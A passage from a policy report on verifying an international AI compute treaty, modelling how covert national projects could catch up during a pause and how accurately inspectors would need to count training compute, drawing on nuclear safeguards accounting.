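Leaked ideas would shorten these times further. If public research supplied half of the progress the project needed, 14 years would become seven. Plan A accepts that algorithms spread easily, and gives this as a main reason for getting most of its progress from larger training runs. A hidden project can learn about a better algorithm by reading, but it still has to obtain the hardware for a larger training run. Some algorithmic progress is also hard to copy, including large collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, software fitted to particular hardware, and methods that work only at large scale.

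Critics of the plan doubt that this is enough. One asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the methods that everyone else had agreed to avoid. Another expected researchers to find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If such an algorithm exists, 500,000 H100-equivalents might be enough for the hidden project, whatever their share of world compute. Defenders of the plan reply that most algorithmic progress has depended on scale. Evidence from public training recipes gives them some support, but it can't rule out a new approach that doesn't depend on scale.

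How far a covert project still has to go matters as much as how fast it moves. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can automate coding. One author says covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began once AI could already do so. A treaty signed late could therefore leave a hidden project with only a few months of full-speed work to do.

The stretch could also become easier to cover during the deal. Under Plan A, lawful developers build AI that matches top human experts by the mid-2030s, and people everywhere can use it. In Gan's calibration, such AI speeds up research tenfold. A hidden project with 0.5% of the research compute starts out at about 7% of full speed, but with stolen top-expert models it would reach about 70%. Plan A would keep these models in guarded data centres with connections so slow that, according to *Introducing Plan A*, copying a model's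 parameters over the network would take decades. The claim that a hidden project needs more than ten years depends heavily on that security.

Ten years would also give inspectors a long time to find the project. One author thinks inspectors would very likely detect a project of this size, and expects lie detectors and better verification technology to make detection reliable by 2040. So even a project that needed only four or five years might not count as strategically significant.

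### When the rival stands still

The comparison with lawful research no longer applies if that research stops, as it would under Plan A, which pauses AI at the top-expert level from 2035 to 2040. During such a pause, a hidden project only has to pass a fixed level of capability to get ahead, even if it progresses slowly.

Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower's speed is

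own research + 0.106 × the capability gap.

The second term is diffusion, the ideas that reach the follower from the leader each month. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. The follower's own research is 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability, a speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would achieve.

If the leader stops, the follower catches up in 12 months instead of six, because there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. A simplified version shows how this works. If own research has a constant speed a, diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month and the starting gap is G, the follower catches up in

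ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

When diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's initial progress, the follower takes twice as long to catch up with a paused leader as its lag before the pause. A paused leader therefore has more time if its rival depends on copying than if the rival makes its own discoveries.

That time shrinks as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months, though neither country is allowed to use it for capability research. A country that starts cheating later starts with more chips, so it catches up sooner even though the capability gap hasn't changed.

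| Months into the pause when cheating begins | Months to catch up, Gan's main example | Months to catch up, leader's compute and no diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.2 |

Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret project are fast enough at the start of the pause, but too slow a year later. They are too slow from the first day if the follower has as much compute as the leader.

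A state gains by waiting to cheat only if it can use the chips added during the pause. Gan assumes that the follower restarts its whole national programme, including everything it has installed during the pause. If inspectors control all the declared chips and the state can cheat only with a hidden stock that doesn't grow, waiting brings no such advantage. Later cheating may even be less dangerous, because the hidden chips age. Controlling new chip production is therefore important even in a treaty that already limits training runs.

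### How long an agreement can hold

Gan then asks how long two countries would voluntarily keep such an agreement. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances without an answer gets 3.2, and the one that keeps waiting gets 0.6. The condition for cooperation follows in three steps:

1. Inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m per month. They find it within a response window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0.
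2. A cheating country can therefore expect 1 + 2.2 × e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good if this is no more than 2.5, which requires a 32% chance of discovery, or m ≥ 0.383/w.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so m can be at most 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056.

Both limits can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056 ≈ 6.9 months. Once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time falls below that minimum. From then on, the countries would lose more from the monitoring needed to deter cheating than they would gain from the agreement.

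Gan chose most of the inputs. The figures for how much countries value survival and control are not based on evidence, and the monitoring cost is illustrative. The lag, the catch-up time and the diffusion rate rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements. The example also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that the leader can restart instantly, and that the leader's own cheating would take 12 months to become decisive, however late it began. Changing some of these inputs changes the result substantially.

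| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The direction of these changes is more credible than the dates. Faster responses and cheaper monitoring make an agreement last longer, while growth in usable compute makes it end sooner. Deterrence also doesn't guarantee prevention. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of escaping discovery until it has caught up.

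Complying states must also be willing to respond to cheating. In Gan's example, which assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so a country that discovers cheating restarts. At the 80% risk in Gan's simulation of a race, a country would rather let its rival go ahead than race, so its threat to restart isn't believable for the first 6.1 months. After that, safety research done during the pause has made racing less dangerous, and cooperation can hold until month 10.4. The more dangerous the parties think AI is, the more they need a response other than racing.

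Plan A provides for destroying the data centres built since the deal began if the deal breaks down, to bring the parties back to roughly where they started. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo explains that after years of growth in compute, developers would otherwise race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as many chips. Destroying the data centres would slow the race, but it would also reverse much of the decline in the hidden chips' relative share. If 200 million chips remained, 500,000 hidden ones would again equal 0.25% of that number.

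### Overtaking a rival and winning the race

Gan's response window ends when the follower passes the leader's frozen position. Overtaking might be decisive if a small lead would let the follower immediately carry out a crippling cyberattack, for example. If the follower would have to build far stronger AI first, the complying state has longer to respond.

In Gan's main example, the leader has nearly four years to respond if what matters is who first reaches AI that surpasses top experts, but only one year if what matters is when the follower takes the lead. A follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader after 12 months. It then has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow, so it would surpass top experts only in about month 48. A leader that waits out the full 36-month pause before restarting would get there in month 39.6. The same formula implies that the leader could wait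 until about month 45 and still finish first.

For a follower with equal compute, the definitions give the same answer. It moves as fast as the leader would, so the leader must restart within 4.4 months to avoid falling behind permanently. A short window is therefore a serious problem between near equals, but against a much smaller project it is a problem only if even a brief lead would be dangerous.

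### From a 10% overshoot to a hidden project

A declared training run that exceeds the cap by 10% almost never matters strategically. Inspectors already know the site, so they can discover the excess quickly, and the parties can deduct it from the state's next run. The advantage is about 5% in task length, which could become significant only if a dangerous threshold lay within that gap or if the parties let repeated overshoots become normal.

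A secret run at five times a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is harder to dismiss, because it yields a model that can handle tasks 2.1 to 2.7 times as long as one trained at the cap, and inspectors may never find the site. How much the run matters depends on what the model adds to those the cheating state can already use. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, everyone may keep using older models of similar size, so the secret model may add little unless it uses much better methods or specialises in a dangerous skill. The same run matters more under Miotti's draft, which would require states to give up such models, because no legal model would match the secret one.

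How much a hidden project with 1.5% of the compute matters depends mainly on whether lawful research continues. If it does, as in the first years of Plan A, the project falls steadily behind. The project would become dangerous only if ideas or models leaked, or if hardware mattered much less than Gan's exponent implies.

The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose has an advantage over Plan A's open research, because it gives a covert project fewer new ideas to copy. But it also stops the complying states from advancing, so a covert project can eventually get ahead of them even if its own progress is slow. Whether it does depends on how far today's permitted models are from automating AI research, and on whether inspectors find the project during the years it needs.

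A covert compute advantage would matter more if the world dismantled its chips. One of Plan A's authors argues that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might gain one in a world that had shut down its chip industry. In that world, the project could have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient by 2040 and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else had made no progress. The author doesn't consider this outcome certain.

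Dismantling compute reduces the number of projects that could become dangerous, but it increases the harm that one surviving project could do. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s would be 0.05% of Plan A's 200 million chips, but 10% of the total if the world kept only a million. In 100 days, that stock could train a model with about 850 times the compute allowed by a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. However, a state that destroyed its chip factories would struggle to replace hidden chips as they failed, and an unlawful data centre might be easier to notice if there were few lawful ones.

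## How much error a treaty's compute accounting can tolerate

Inspectors will never count a state's compute exactly, so a treaty's parties have to decide how large a discrepancy to accept. They can choose the largest advantage they would let a cheating state have, then use the earlier calculations to solve for the compute error that would produce it. For a single declared training run, an error of 10–20% is usually harmless. But if inspectors can't explain what a large national stock of chips did for 1% of the time, the chips could have completed hundreds of training runs at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

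### Working backwards from an acceptable advantage

Multiplying training compute by r multiplies the length of tasks a model can handle by r^e, where e is the compute elasticity. If the parties accept tasks that are longer by a fraction x, then

r = (1 + x)^(1/e).

If the parties accept a 10% increase in task length (x = 0.1), they could overlook about 23% excess compute (r ≈ 1.23) under the elasticity of 0.454 estimated by Whitfill and colleagues, or about 17% (r ≈ 1.17) under the higher estimate of 0.62.

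They may prefer to set the limit in time. If better algorithms make compute g times as productive each year, the lag formula gives the largest acceptable ratio for a lag of t years as

r = gᵗ.

For one month, this is 3.5^(1/12) ≈ 1.11 or 6^(1/12) ≈ 1.16 at the two central rates of algorithmic progress.

The last column of the table covers a state that keeps the same excess year after year in both training and research. Its algorithms improve as well, so its effective compute rises by about r^1.95 instead of r. (These and the later conversions are this report's own calculations.)

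| Largest acceptable advantage | Compute ratio, one training run | Compute ratio, lasting excess in training and research |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks 10% longer | 1.17–1.23 | 1.08–1.11 |
| Tasks 50% longer | 1.92–2.44 | 1.40–1.58 |
| One month of lag | 1.11–1.16 | 1.05–1.08 |
| Three months of lag | 1.37–1.57 | 1.17–1.26 |
| Six months of lag | 1.87–2.45 | 1.38–1.58 |

Automated research would tighten the limit further. Suppose two parties are racing from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts, and they want the loser to be within a twentieth of the finish when the winner gets there. If AI doesn't speed up research along the way, one side can have 11% more research compute than the other. If AI makes research ten times as fast by the end, the limit falls to 3%. The 3% figure could be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.6%, depending on how strongly research speed responds to compute. Few published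 error ranges for compute estimates are that small, so parties who feared such a race couldn't rely on equal compute to keep it level.

Governments must choose which advantage to accept, because the formulas don't determine it. They faced a similar choice in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that neither number came from a technical expert. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections could also be used for spying, so each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

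Some of the uncertainty helped opponents of a ban. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it was to do unnoticed. Daley expects the same in the debate over compute, with critics presenting every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the treaty. An agreed tolerance would help negotiators answer some of these critics, because an evasion that yields less than the tolerated advantage doesn't matter.

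### How accurately compute can be counted

Outsiders can't estimate a model's training compute to anywhere near the ratios in the table. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the methods behind its database of models, gives 90% ranges of a factor of 3 in either direction for its most confident category, 10 for the next and 31 for speculative estimates. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

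Developers' own records are much more accurate. For Llama 3.1 405B, multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, the 2025 study for the European Commission, a detailed count that accounts for long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

Estimating compute from the hardware is less precise unless inspectors know the chips' utilisation, which is the share of their top speed that they reach in practice. Utilisation is typically between 20% and 60% in language model training, so an estimate based only on the number of chips and hours has a threefold range. In the study, hardware and parameter estimates differed by at most a factor of 2, even when analysts had to guess some of the inputs. Breakdowns add little error. A chip failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, but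 this lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

Electricity records offer a rougher check. By Epoch AI's formula, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed would then use about 380 megawatt-hours. But the same amount of electricity could power a run of anywhere from 2 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on utilisation and on whether the chips used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes tamper-detecting power meters that could be added to existing chips, but notes that the meters can't show what computation the chips performed. Power records are therefore better for confirming that chips were idle than for measuring what active chips did.

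The only official accuracy standard so far is in the European Commission's guidelines (2025), which call for estimates that developers believe are accurate to within 30%. A developer that reported 10²⁴ FLOP could then have used 1.3 × 10²⁴, an advantage of about two months. If two developers reported the same figure but erred in opposite directions, their real compute could differ by a factor of 1.86, or four to six months. A 30% margin is good enough for the EU, which uses the figure to decide which models need closer scrutiny, but it is loose for a ban.

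### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

A random error makes some counts too high and others too low. A systematic error pushes every count the same way. If n sites of equal size each have an independent random error of σ, and all share a systematic error of typical size b, the error in the total is

√(σ²/n + b²).

Suppose a state uses 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, spread equally over 100 data centres, and each centre's count has a random error of 10%. Most of the errors cancel, so the total is off by only about 1%, or 10²⁴ FLOP. If every centre instead undercounts by 10%, the errors don't cancel and the total is 10²⁵ FLOP too low, which is enough uncounted compute for ten training runs at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

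Measuring more sites doesn't reduce an error that all the measurements share. With a random error of 10% per site and a shared error of 3%, the total is uncertain by 3.2% for 100 sites and still by 3.0% for 10,000.

A cheating state would therefore want to undercount consistently, either by reporting slightly low utilisation everywhere or by moving work into categories the rules exclude. The European Commission's guidelines exclude exploratory research, the parent models used in distillation, reward models used in training, and publicly accessible synthetic data. These exclusions make sense for a rule aimed at companies. If a treaty copied them, a state could train a large teacher model without counting its compute and distil it into a declared one, or publish its synthetic data so that the compute used to generate it no longer counted.

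Inspectors can look for a shared error by measuring the same work in different ways. A 10% shortfall in one site's chip logs, compared with what the model's size and training data imply, would mean little, but the same shortfall at every site would be suspicious. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the declared work, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, though that requires a data centre both sides trust. *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes treating a more than tenfold difference between two estimates as evidence of a violation. That threshold may suit a regulator dealing with incomplete paperwork, but a treaty would need a far lower one.

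### Lessons from plutonium accounting

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. To check whether any has gone missing, inspectors calculate

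material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

In plants that handle powders and liquids, they expect the result to differ from zero, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to the equipment. So they check whether the difference is too big for measurement error to explain.

At large nuclear plants, measurement error can hide large losses of material. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes an estimate for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, where one significant quantity was about 0.1% of the plutonium passing through each year and the measurement error was about 1%. With a 95% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the smallest loss inspectors can detect is 3.29 times the measurement error. At Rokkasho, that was 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant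 quantities.

The same factor shows how accurately inspectors would have to measure the compute used in a declared training run. To catch an excess that lengthens the tasks a model can complete by 10%, they would need a standard error of 5–7%. To catch an excess equivalent to a one-month lag, they would need 3–5%, and for a three-month lag, 11–17%. With full access to the developer's records, the three-month standard looks achievable, but the one-month standard looks difficult.

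A large stock of chips poses the same problem as Rokkasho, but worse. In 100 days, 10 million H100s could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. To rule out a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP by accounting alone, inspectors would have to explain all but 0.0012% of that compute, which no accounting system is likely to achieve.

Limiting the connections between chips could make the task manageable. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with too little bandwidth between groups to train a model together efficiently. One group of H100s working full-time would need about 90 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If inspectors could account for all but 1% of the group's time, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in the unexplained time would take about 25 years. The inspectors could then tolerate an error of 1% instead of 0.0012%, unless developers learned to train models over slow connections. This wouldn't be enough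 to enforce a ban on research, because the unexplained time across all groups could still allow about 85,000 experiments of 10²² FLOP every 100 days.

Inspectors also have to find a violation in time. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, spent fuel in one to three months, and low-enriched uranium in 3 to 12 months. Its traditional goals were to detect a diversion of these materials within one month, three months and a year, respectively. The equivalent time for compute can be very short, since a declared cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, long before the next monthly inspection. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden run gives no warning if someone has already copied the model. Large clusters therefore need continuous monitoring or built-in limits, even if their monthly accounts are accurate.

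Nuclear accounting has also been slow to resolve discrepancies. By 1994, a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator believed it was stuck in the equipment, but the instruments that measured it there had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity. The operator eventually spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced the gap was below 10 kilograms.

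Inspectors of compute couldn't settle a dispute by weighing material, because chip-hours leave none behind. They would have only logs, copies of the model and whatever work they could rerun. If a state destroyed this evidence, inspectors might never learn whether a gap in the records came from a broken sensor or a training run. A compute treaty therefore needs rules for preserving records and for what happens if they are missing.

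The amount of compute that matters isn't fixed either. The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as algorithms improve, while eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in thirty years as it is now. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI system would take today, so the parties have no equivalent of a significant quantity. There isn't even an agreed way to measure training compute, according to *The role of compute thresholds*, whereas nuclear inspectors have published target values for the uncertainty of their measurements.

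### Safety margins and falling caps

The simplest protection against honest errors is to set the working limit below the level the parties want no model to exceed. Suppose that level is 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, and the true figure could be up to 20% above the count. They would set the limit at 10²⁴/1.2 ≈ 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Lawful models would then handle tasks 8–11% shorter than under a limit of 10²⁴, a small loss that falls on everyone equally. A state could deliberately use up the margin, but its models would still stay below 10²⁴ FLOP.

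Algorithmic progress makes compute 3.5 to 6 times as productive each year. At that rate, it would use up the same 20% margin in five to eight weeks, so an annual review of the cap would come far too late.

The parties could agree on a schedule in advance, for example halving the cap every six months. If algorithms improve 3.5x a year, the effective compute of the largest lawful run would then fall by about 12% a year. At 6x, it would rise by 50% a year. The parties wouldn't know the rate beforehand, so they would have to correct the schedule as they learned more. *Training Compute Thresholds* favours a standing expert body that can adjust a threshold at any time, rather than fixed review dates, although this makes planning harder for developers.

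The study, written for a regulator, treats lowering a threshold as a last resort because a lower one would cover many older models. A treaty could exempt those models, but it would also need a rule for training runs under way when the cap falls. A run can take six months, and in that time a cap that kept pace with algorithmic progress would fall by a factor of 1.9 to 2.4. Applying the cap in force on a run's planned completion date would stop developers from starting long runs early to avoid the next cut.

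Falling caps also demand better accounting. If the cap drops to a sixth, the compute that inspectors can leave unexplained drops to a sixth as well. The tolerance in months shrinks too, because a falling cap lengthens the lag from any excess. If the parties divide the cap by d each year, the largest acceptable ratio is

r = (g/d)ᵗ.

If the cap halves every year, a one-month limit allows an excess of only 5–10%, rather than 11–16%. If the cap falls as fast as algorithms improve, the formula allows no excess, and the parties should set the tolerance in task length instead.

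### Whether compute tracks capability closely enough

Some critics would say that this precision is misplaced. *Training Compute Thresholds* discusses the AI researcher Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between compute and capability is becoming less predictable. Small models often outperform larger ones, and a count of training compute leaves out the effects of better data, better optimisation and the computation a model uses while answering. If two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in what they can do, a fixed tolerance of 20% seems arbitrary.

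The study's answer is that regulators can adjust the threshold, and that the EU can also designate a model as risky based on its capabilities, however much compute it used. That is a good answer for a law that picks out models for scrutiny, but it helps a treaty less, because a ban has to stop a training run before anyone can test the model.

A better reply to Hooker is that the tolerance depends on how the model a state trained compares with the one it could have trained at the cap using the same methods. If those methods make every operation three times as productive, they improve both models, and a 20% excess has about the same effect as before. Hooker's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that any particular cap is safe, but a weaker reason to think a small excess adds more than a little capability.

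The reply does not hold if the extra compute is used where it has an unusually large effect. For example, a state that puts a 10% excess into reinforcement learning on a model that has had little of it could gain far more capability than the elasticities imply. Separate limits for each stage of training would guard against this better than a tighter limit on the total.

The loose link between compute and capability is also a reason not to demand too much precision. Cutting the error on a declared run from 20% to 5% removes uncertainty equal to one or two months of algorithmic progress, and it may require access that exposes a state's methods and military projects. Daley warns that demands for more certainty lead to more intrusive inspections, which make states more afraid of spying and less willing to cooperate. For most treaties, inspectors would do better to accept an error of 10–20% on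 declared runs and use their access to look for consistent undercounts and undeclared chips.
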